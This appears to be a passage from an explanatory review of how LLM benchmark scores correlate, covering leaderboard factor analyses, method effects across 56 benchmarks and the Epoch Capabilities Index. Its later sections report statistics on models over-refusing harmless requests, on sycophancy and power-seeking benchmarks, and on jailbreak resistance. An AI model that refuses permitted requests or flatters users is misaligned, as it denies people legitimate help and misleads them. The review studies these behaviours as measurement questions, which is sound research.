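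The table compares five-factor models of these transformed scores. The first two measures show how closely each model reproduces the correlations. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) weigh the likelihood of the data under each model against the number of parameters it estimates.

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
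| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The model without size reproduces the correlations slightly better, while the model with size has the better AIC and BIC, which Kearns regards as evidence for the structured model. But that model also uses data on the size of each language model, which the other does not. When a variable explains a share R² of the variance along one direction in the scores, including it should lower the AIC by about −n ln(1 − R²) for n models. With 4,395 models, the observed drop of 3,295 corresponds to an R² of 0.53, which is within the range of 0.38 to 0.55 that Kearns reports for the link between size and the three main factors. The better AIC may therefore show only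 that size helps to predict scores.

Kearns also concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. In ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the factors explain, whereas the largest factor in the structured model accounts for 41%. However, the structured model both includes size and uses transformed scores. The last row of the table shows that, with transformed scores, the dominant factor splits up in almost the same way whether or not the structured model includes size.

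The three factors have plausible themes. Simple counting, table look-up and formula reading load most on the first, sarcasm and causal judgement on the second, and keeping track of changes over several steps on the third. Scores on the first factor rise among fairly small models and scores on the third mostly among the largest, so the factors might partly sort the subtasks by difficulty instead of by skill.

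### Predicting a subtask that the model has not seen

A good estimate of a capability should also predict performance on tasks that weren't used to make the estimate. Ruan and colleagues pursued this aim in 2024 with what they called observational scaling laws. They took seven benchmark scores for 77 models and treated the first three principal components as capabilities. These components explained 96.7% of the variance and predicted performance on harder tasks better than model size or training computation, which ordinary scaling laws use.

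Kearns compared the two approaches by leaving out each of the 19 subtasks in turn. Each approach estimated capabilities from the other 18 subtasks, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask, and used it to predict the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone.

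The structured model's advantage over principal components is uncertain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637. Pairing the two errors for each subtask gives a more sensitive test, but the p-value is still about 0.18. One subtask, on working out when somebody could have visited a place, accounts for 70% of the gap between the average errors. Without it, the averages are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

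Predicting from size alone gives more than twice the error of either method, even with that subtask excluded. Scores on other subtasks therefore contain information about a model that its parameter count does not, so the subtasks probably have more in common than size.

### Is size a nuisance or part of the ability?

Reading and arithmetic both improve with age, so they correlate strongly among children aged 6 to 12 and less strongly among children of the same age. Controlling for age shows whether children who read well for their age also tend to be good at arithmetic for their age, but the differences in skill between older and younger children are still real.

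The size of a language model raises the same issue. A larger model may answer more questions correctly because it reasons better or knows more, in which case subtracting the effect of size would remove real differences in ability. But if larger models did better only because they had memorised more leaked test questions, subtracting it would remove a nuisance. Scores would rise with size under either explanation, so the leaderboard cannot show which is correct. Kearns models size as acting through capabilities, but cautions that the data in the thesis cannot support causal conclusions.

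Which correlation to use depends on the decision. The ordinary correlation suits someone deciding whether to move from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, because improvement with size is central to that decision. Someone choosing among models that fit on one computer needs the partial correlation, controlling for size. If two categories correlated at 0.8 overall but 0.1 among models of similar size, a merged score would hide most of the differences that matter when choosing among those models.

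### One pair at 0.96 and another that changes sign

BBH and MMLU-Pro are the most strongly correlated pair of benchmarks on the leaderboard. *BenchScope* reports a correlation of 0.96 between them. In seven narrower groups of models, the correlation ranged from 0.88, among models with at least 30 billion parameters, to 0.97, in the Qwen family. Model size is unlikely to explain all of this. To produce a correlation of 0.96 by itself, size would have to correlate at 0.98 with both benchmarks, and even the BBH subtask most closely related to size has a much lower correlation with it.

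Two scores that agree this closely can still rank individual models very differently. When *BenchScope* dropped MMLU-Pro from the average, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The leader also changed in 38% of 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader under equal weights ranks only 441st in MATH.

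*BenchScope* also looked for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking, and the best set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, even though the two are redundant. The full average counts their shared ranking twice, so a subset that also counts it twice will match the average well. The correlation doesn't show whether that ranking should count twice.

The correlation between MATH and MuSR changes sign, from about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard to −0.635 in the curated set of 188 models. *BenchScope* chose these models because their scores on individual subtasks were public, and well-known models are over-represented among them. The paper's partial correlations do not support its explanation that the reversal comes largely from the mix of model sizes. With size held constant, the correlation is +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size and −0.625 in the curated set.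 If the mix of sizes were the main reason, these two figures should be similar.

The same is true of most other pairs with negative correlations in the set of 188.

| Pair | Correlation | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MuSR | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| GPQA and MATH | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| GPQA and IFEval | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| BBH and MATH | −0.21 | −0.02 |
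| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | −0.15 | −0.48 |

Controlling for model size removes the negative correlation only for the pair BBH and MATH. In four pairs it makes the correlation more negative, which means that differences in size had made the negative relationship look weaker. MATH and MuSR are also negatively correlated among models of similar size, at −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones.

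The way the models were chosen could produce such a reversal. For two scores with the same spread, the correlation equals (S − D) / (S + D), where S is the variance of their sum and D is the variance of their difference. At a correlation of +0.5, S is three times D. If the set includes only models with similar totals, whatever their balance between the two skills, S shrinks while D stays the same, and the correlation becomes negative once S is smaller than D. To move the correlation from +0.5 to −0.64, the standard deviation of the totals would have to shrink to about 27% of its original value. That is a severe restriction, though 161 of the 188 models do have at least 14 billion parameters. Differences in training could also explain the reversal, and *BenchScope* mentions both explanations.

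A negative correlation also limits what an average can convey. Give two scores a standard deviation of 1 and add them. The sum has a covariance of 1 + ρ with each score and a variance of 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. The sum therefore correlates with each score at

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Unequal weights would raise the average's correlation with one score and lower it with the other, so no average with positive weights can correlate more strongly with both than an equally weighted one. This limit is 0.99 for BBH and MMLU-Pro. For MATH and MuSR, it is 0.87 across the whole leaderboard but only 0.42 in the set of 188. *BenchScope* proves the limit for Pearson correlations and applies it to Spearman correlations, which is correct for an average of ranks.

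### Testing the benchmark labels

The correlations so far compare total scores, which assumes that the questions in each benchmark belong together. Hardy and colleagues tested that assumption on individual questions with confirmatory factor analysis. Exploratory factor analysis allows every test to load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which questions load on which factors and fix all other loadings at zero. The software estimates the remaining loadings, calculates the correlations the hypothesis implies, and compares them with the observed ones. For example, if the benchmarks measured six unrelated abilities, answers to a MATH question and a GPQA question should not correlate, so a correlation between them would count against that hypothesis.

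Hardy and colleagues compared six hypotheses. Fitting all 20,000 or so questions at once was impractical, so they repeatedly drew small random samples from each benchmark. The table gives median results. Held-out accuracy is the probability that the fitted model assigns a higher chance of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

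| Structure | Assumption | Comparative fit index | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One factor | A single ability for all questions | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Second-order | Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities with any pattern of correlations | 0.76 | 0.55 |
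| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may correlate | 0.86 | 0.58 |

In the bifactor model, each question loads on the general factor and on the factor for its own benchmark, so questions from different benchmarks share only the general factor.

The results rule out six unrelated abilities, which fit the correlations very badly, but they distinguish less clearly among the other factor models. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it combines good fit with the highest held-out accuracy, but it is only 0.01 more accurate than independent factors. Its fit index of 0.80 is well below the usual minimum of 0.95, although they argue that such cut-offs are unsuited to data on this scale.

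They attribute the poor accuracy of the two most flexible models to overfitting, which would be surprising with data from thousands of language models. Independent factors are a special case of correlated factors, in which every correlation is zero. Allowing 15 correlations should not reduce accuracy from 0.90 to nearly chance, so the method of estimating the factor scores may partly explain the drop.

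A model with more factors will usually fit better even if the factors mean nothing. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels among the questions, keeping the number of questions per label the same, and refitted the models. The averages from this analysis differ slightly from the medians above. The single-factor model, which doesn't use the labels, had a fit index of 0.760. The bifactor model reached 0.843 with the true labels and 0.797 with shuffled ones. The shuffled labels therefore produced about 45% of the improvement over the single-factor model that the true labels did.

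The remaining 55% indicates that questions from the same benchmark have something in common beyond the general factor. But the labels miss a lot. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that stayed correlated under every structure, which they suggest reflects quirks of evaluation shared across benchmarks. They also warn that bifactor models tend to overstate the general factor with human test-takers, and that nobody has established whether this is true for language models.

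### What the specific factors respond to

Hardy and colleagues used the bifactor model to test whether size and tuning affect the general factor or only particular benchmarks. The table gives the estimated difference for a tenfold increase in parameters, and for running a model with a chat template, the prompt format that developers use for models tuned to follow instructions. The units are roughly standard deviations. The figures in brackets, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how stable each estimate was across samples of questions.

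| Factor | Ten times the parameters | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | 1.82 (0.99) |
| MATH | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.86) |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| GPQA | 0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| MuSR | 0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| BBH | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |

Larger models score higher mainly on the general factor. Among the specific factors, only MMLU-Pro's has a sizeable association with model size, which makes sense if larger models store more facts. The paper's text says the MuSR factor declines slightly with size, but the coefficient is slightly positive and too unstable to mean much.

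Models evaluated with a chat template show the opposite pattern, with much higher scores on the IFEval factor and slightly lower scores on the general one. This is fairly good evidence that IFEval measures something besides general ability, because a known difference between models affects it far more than the other benchmarks. However, the template is part of the prompt, so some of the difference may come from how the software presented the questions rather than from what the models had learned.

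The template could also help explain the negative correlations in the set of 188. Models run with it tend to score higher on the IFEval and MATH factors and lower on the GPQA and MuSR factors. In that set, IFEval and MATH each correlate negatively with both GPQA and MuSR, while GPQA and MuSR correlate with each other at +0.69. A mixture of models run with and without the template would produce this pattern. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may impair the kind of reasoning that MuSR requires. Comparing the same models with and without a template would show how much of the difference in scores is due to the prompt.

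The table shows no effects on BBH's specific factor. Hardy and colleagues infer that progress on BBH comes from general ability rather than anything unique to the benchmark. That fits BBH's correlation of 0.96 with MMLU-Pro, but two problems weaken the evidence. In held-out data, the BBH factor had a reliability of only 0.25, compared with 0.68 for IFEval's and 0.62 for MATH's. BBH also mixes very different puzzles, so a single factor could hide a real effect on some of them.

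Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average keeps the broad order but changes which models are at the very top. The two rankings correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top 10% stay there, but only one model in the top 1% keeps its place in that group. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Another possible cause is that some models lead the average because they are exceptionally good at IFEval or MATH, and the general factor leaves out that kind of strength.

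### Why thousands of copies are not thousands of observations

Developers made most models on the leaderboard by fine-tuning a base model such as Llama or Qwen (training it a little further) or by merging several existing models into one. The resulting models usually keep most of the base model's strengths and weaknesses.

In an extreme case, a leaderboard might contain 1,000 exact copies of one model and 1,000 of another. If the first is better at both algebra and history, the two categories correlate at exactly 1 across the 2,000 entries. If it is better at algebra but worse at history, they correlate at −1. Either way, the correlation reflects only one comparison between two models, however many copies are uploaded.

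For less exact copies, a standard approximation gives the number of independent models that would provide the same precision:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × a × b)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number in each family, and a and b are the shares of variance in the two scores that lie between families. Hardy and colleagues sorted the models into 119 families by architecture and generation. With 4,395 models, that is about 37 per family. If half the variance in each score lies between families, the leaderboard is equivalent to about 440 independent models. If 90% does, it is equivalent to about 146. Unequal family sizes would reduce these numbers further, because the most popular base models would then dominate the correlations.

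Several hundred independent models are still far more than most studies have, and the leaderboard's strong correlations do not depend on having thousands. When Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies from an earlier version of the leaderboard, their results hardly changed. The smaller factors are more sensitive to the number of independent models. Kearns kept five factors because parallel analysis found five components larger than chance would produce among 4,395 independent models. In random data for 19 tests, the largest component has an eigenvalue of about 1.14 with that many models but about 1.46 with 440, so some of the smaller factors might not exceed the higher threshold. The sixth component, which appeared after Kearns removed size, was barely above the original threshold.

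*BenchScope* gives a confidence interval of −0.71 to −0.54 for the correlation between MATH and MuSR in the set of 188 models. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every model as an independent observation. Resampling whole model families, as Desai and colleagues do, would give a more realistic range.

Copies can also shift a correlation in a consistent direction, and collecting more of them doesn't correct that. If many people fine-tune the same base model for mathematics, the leaderboard's correlations partly reflect what was popular to upload. Hardy and colleagues estimated that 8.6% of the variation in scores is linked to the contributor, which they define by the uploading account and whether the model and its base remain available. Architecture is linked to 4.2%, and the type of tuning and deployment to 1.9%. Another 43% reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks,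 which don't affect how models rank within a benchmark. Excluding that 43%, contributors account for about 15% of the variation.

The 8.6% figure shows that entries from the same contributor tend to resemble one another. It doesn't show that contributors cause that share of the variation, because an account may stand for a training recipe, a collection of data, a large budget or a preference for one base model, and the leaderboard doesn't record enough to separate these.

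Hardy and colleagues give each contributor a separate effect when estimating the effects of size and tuning. This accounts for one person uploading twenty variants of a model, but not fully for twenty people each uploading a variant of the same base model, because the analysis still treats those entries as unrelated after adjusting for size and tuning. Adding an effect for each base model would fix this, and they note that their method allows it.

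## Fifty-six benchmarks: shared concept against shared answer format

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models run with a chat template scored much higher on one benchmark and lower on others, and the prompt format may explain part of the difference. Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they present questions or score answers in the same way, even if they require different skills. Psychologists call this a method effect. Desai and colleagues looked for method effects in 56 benchmarks, using a design from 1959.

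### Two concepts and two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every psychological test combines a trait, the concept it should measure, with a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. Separating the two takes at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The correlations between all these tests form a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses the numbers from their invented example, relabeled for AI models, with reliabilities in brackets.

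| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, written | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | (0.89) | | | |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The two correlations of 0.57 are between tests of the same concept in different formats. If the concept is real, they should be well above zero (convergent evidence) and higher than the correlations of 0.22 between tests that share neither concept nor format.

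A harder requirement is that tests of different concepts in the same format should also correlate below 0.57. The multiple-choice tests narrowly meet this requirement, at 0.51, but the written tests fail it, at 0.68, because written knowledge scores agree more with written reasoning scores than with multiple-choice knowledge scores. Tests that meet both requirements provide discriminant evidence, meaning that they can tell the two concepts apart. If format had no effect, all four correlations between knowledge and reasoning would be about equal, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates the size of the method effect, as long as the tests are similarly reliable.

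Method effects can be very large. In one animal study that Campbell and Fiske cite, hunger and thirst measured on an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

Their classic example of a failed concept is social intelligence. In data from 1936, three subtests of social intelligence correlated at 0.28 on average with one another, but at 0.33 with subtests of "mental alertness" that used a different kind of task. High correlations with tests of something else can count against a test as much as low correlations with tests of the same thing.

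### Fifty-three models and eleven concepts

Desai and colleagues ran 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families. They grouped similar benchmarks under the same label, based on what each benchmark's own paper said it measured. They used the existing categories from HELM, a public suite of tests, where it had them. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias).

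Some labels are broad, such as "unsafe behavior," which covers both hazardous knowledge of biology and a tendency to agree with the user. The researchers list this vagueness as a limitation of their study because it makes weak correlations hard to interpret. Some valid measures also combine parts that need not correlate at all.

They dropped eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because the scores depended on following an answer format. In one of them, bAbI, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52.

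For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated Spearman correlations between every pair and averaged them by concept. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole model families at random, with replacement, and recalculated the averages. A family could appear twice in one draw and not at all in another, so the resulting intervals reflect how much the averages depend on which families the study included.

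### One shared ability or two

The researchers also compared benchmarks question by question, using the 37 with right-or-wrong answers. They predicted each answer with a formula from item response theory:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

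For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of the formula to 80% of the answers. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then used each version to predict the remaining 20% of answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the same measure of held-out accuracy that Hardy and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than chance. ΔAUC is the AUC with two abilities minus the AUC with one.

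A ΔAUC near zero means one ability predicts the answers as well as two. Like a high correlation, it does not prove that the benchmarks require the same skill. A clearly positive value means some models are relatively better at one of the two benchmarks. Even clearly positive values are small, because both versions also include the difficulty of each question, which accounts for much of their predictive power.

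| Pair of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept (knowledge or reasoning) | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept (any except privacy) | 0.032 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The published intervals around these values are very narrow, such as 0.0319 to 0.0326 for benchmarks with the same safety concept. They come from resampling questions, so they leave out the uncertainty due to having only 53 models.

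The formula also assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. Desai and colleagues say this is probably untrue of some benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends testing this assumption with factor analysis of individual questions, which can show whether formatting or leaked answers also affect the scores.

### Capability concepts overlap, safety concepts disagree

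Knowledge and reasoning fail the test for separate concepts, because one shared ability fits a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark slightly better than it fits two reasoning benchmarks. The rankings also support this conclusion. Excluding summarization, which is distinct, two benchmarks with the same capability label correlate no more highly on average than two with different labels.

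The testing conditions may have hidden some of the difference between knowledge and reasoning. Models had five tokens, or a few characters, for a multiple-choice answer, and on MATH they had to give only the final answer. Writing out the steps had helped GPT-4o far more on MMLU-Pro than on the more knowledge-based MMLU. Without written steps, a reasoning test could resemble a knowledge test more closely, although some models in the study, such as o1, work through a problem before they answer.

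The average correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label is 0.29 lower than between benchmarks with the same capability label. Many correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias are near or below zero. The gap is larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak early models do not explain it.

Noise may explain part of the weak agreement. Several bias scores are differences between a model's results for two groups, and subtraction removes what the two results share but combines their errors. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise the original 1959 method for using raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error. They recommend using several measures of each combination of trait and method, so that a statistical model can correct for the error. Desai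 and colleagues do not correct their rank correlations in this way, but they do not treat weak agreement as proof of bad benchmarks.

### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as capability tests do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this in an earlier generation of models. They took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with safety scores in which higher always meant safer.

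| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

They warned that developers could present gains in general capability as progress on safety. They also suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how a model behaves may not, but they cautioned against assuming this without measuring it.

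Whether a safety measure correlates with capability can depend on the scoring rule alone. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, on MMLU. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it ranks models mostly by accuracy.

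In the newer study, Desai and colleagues report that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The average difference in absolute correlation is only 0.04, so this is much weaker evidence than their finding that safety benchmarks disagree.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. Scores on the two have an average correlation of −0.42, so models that are better at declining harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones. The pair also has the highest ΔAUC of any two concepts.

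This is a strong reason to report both scores rather than only their average. A model that refuses 95% of all requests, harmful or not, scores 95 on harmful requests and 5 on harmless ones, for an average of 50. A model that refuses 5% of all requests has the same average, with the two scores reversed.

But separate scores need not mean separate abilities. Suppose every model estimates how dangerous a request is and refuses above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the refusal score and reduces the over-refusal score, so a single setting could produce the whole inverse relationship. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between the rates of refusing harmful and harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are close to the boundary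 between what the models accept and reject, as we would expect if they used a threshold.

The high ΔAUC does not rule out a single threshold. In a formula with one ability, more ability raises both scores, so the formula fits badly whenever the two scores move in opposite directions. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behavior scores before comparing them with capability. They do not describe doing so for refusal and over-refusal.

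A second ability, telling harmful requests from harmless ones, could still matter. A model that does this well can score 90 on both tests. In the newer study the inverse relationship is far from perfect, and it is weaker among recent models (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51), which might be because recent models make this distinction better. But Cui and colleagues compared two parts of one benchmark, built from similar prompts, while the −0.42 is an average across many different benchmarks, so their higher figure may be partly due to a shared method.

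### Does format matter more than concept?

The bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If these were two general traits, gender bias scores from different benchmarks should agree. But the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark is 0.72 higher than the average for the same group on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average for the same group on different benchmarks is at most 0.28. A model's gender bias score therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

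Desai and colleagues then compared format and concept across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format.

| Formats distinguished | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact-match text, text scored by an AI judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
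| AI judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

When the benchmarks are divided into three answer formats, shared concept and shared format both predict similar rankings, and format is the stronger predictor. When they are divided only into judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the effect of concept disappears. The researchers conclude that shared use of a judge predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does.

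The second result is much weaker than its coefficient suggests, because AI judges score nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The study's list of benchmarks gives the following pairs.

| Pair | Same concept | Same format (judge or other) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judge-scored refusal benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 36 |
| Two reasoning or two comprehension benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 29 |
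| Multiple-choice refusal with judge-scored refusal | Yes | No | 9 |
| Reasoning with comprehension | No | Yes | 16 |
| Multiple-choice refusal with reasoning or comprehension | No | Yes | 10 |
| Judge-scored refusal with reasoning or comprehension | No | No | 90 |

Only nine of the 190 pairs share a concept but not a format, and all nine involve the same benchmark, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. If that benchmark is unusual for any other reason, the regression will count the difference as an effect of format. The version with three formats has more such pairs, because it treats multiple-choice and written reasoning tests as different formats. When those two formats are merged, the pairs no longer count in favour of concept.

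The unusual refusal benchmark correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, and it groups with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. The quirks of one judge are unlikely to explain the grouping, because replacing the default judge on four benchmarks left the regression results essentially unchanged, and several other benchmarks use their own judges.

A more plausible explanation is that choosing the safe option from a list tests whether a model recognises safe behavior, while writing a reply tests whether it refuses. If so, the difference in format is partly a difference in what the benchmarks measure. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that what one tester considers a nuisance may be the trait another wants to study.

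### BBQ: a bias test that ranks models like a reasoning test

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers from a model. In one, new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the 78-year-old greeted everyone eagerly while the 22-year-old held back, unable to remember some names, so the correct answer becomes the 22-year-old.

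A model might choose the 78-year-old in the short version because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly about what the text supports. Both errors lower accuracy equally. BBQ's separate bias score is based on how many of the answers other than "unknown" reflect the stereotype (*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, 2025). Parrish and colleagues scale it so that 0 means no preference and 100 means always following the stereotype. For the short, ambiguous questions, they also multiply it by the share of wrong answers.

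Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and splits the other 40 evenly for and against the stereotype. Its accuracy is 60% and its bias score is 0. A second model answers "unknown" to 80 of the questions and follows the stereotype in the other 20. It is more accurate, at 80%, but also more biased, with a score of 100 × 0.2 = 20.

To test what BBQ accuracy measures, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic. They took BBQ accuracy's average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues also linked a test of social bias to reasoning.

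The correlation may mean that BBQ measures general capability rather than reasoning specifically, because the study could not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. The bias benchmarks also correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test related to capability would seem out of place among them.

Scores on the two versions of the BBQ questions may also relate differently to capability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for the longer questions and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. With 26 models, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.90 and −0.67 to 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) lists an accuracy and a bias score for each version, but the relabelling test averaged the two accuracies, which could hide a similar difference in newer models.

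According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from their set that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A more capable model could score higher on it without being any less likely to stereotype.

### What removing the general factor could change

Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor that raises scores on most capability tests, but they suggest doing so in future work. Removing it could reverse the finding that knowledge and reasoning are indistinguishable. If knowledge tests loaded at 0.9 on the general factor, and reasoning tests loaded at 0.7 on it and at 0.3 on a separate reasoning skill, then removing the general factor would leave the reasoning tests correlated with each other but not with the knowledge tests.

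| Pair | Correlation | With the general factor removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.81 | 0 |
| Both reasoning | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One of each | 0.63 | 0 |

In this example, reasoning tests correlate less with one another than with knowledge tests, even though they share a skill that knowledge tests lack. The ΔAUC values have the same order, with knowledge pairs agreeing best and reasoning pairs worst. With the study's eight reasoning and five knowledge benchmarks, the average correlation in the example would be 0.64 within a concept and 0.63 between concepts, so a real reasoning skill would go unnoticed.

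Noisier reasoning tests could produce the same order without any separate skill. If each test loaded at 0.7 on the general factor and on no other factor, the tests would correlate with one another at 0.49, and removing the general factor would reduce that correlation to zero. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

Controlling for general capability might also weaken the inverse relationship between refusal and over-refusal. Ren and colleagues found correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. If refusal correlated with capability at −0.4 and over-refusal scores at +0.4, capability alone would produce a correlation of −0.16 between the two. Holding capability constant would change their correlation from −0.42 to about −0.31, so most of the relationship would remain.

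The apparent effect of format could also shrink. Reasoning and comprehension tests share a format in the two-way comparison, but they may correlate mainly because capable models do well on both. For the same reason, BBQ accuracy would probably correlate less with the reasoning tests.

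## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one dimension and two explanations of it

Removing general capability from a set of benchmark scores requires an estimate of each model's general capability. Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty benchmarks into one number. It predicts most individual benchmark scores well, even though the benchmarks supposedly test very different things. Epoch has proposed two explanations for this, and psychologists have debated similar explanations of human test scores for over a century.

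### One scale for models and benchmarks

Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, so two models may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the index compares such models through others that took both tests. The formula is the one that Desai and colleagues applied to single questions, but here it describes whole benchmarks and includes a slope:

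expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability is enough to solve most of them.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2.5, both with a slope of 2. Model A scores 27% on the easy benchmark, which implies a capability of 1. Model B scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, and both results imply a capability of 2. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which implies a capability of 3. Models A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, but the method can place them two units apart because Model B was tested on both benchmarks.

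A program has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

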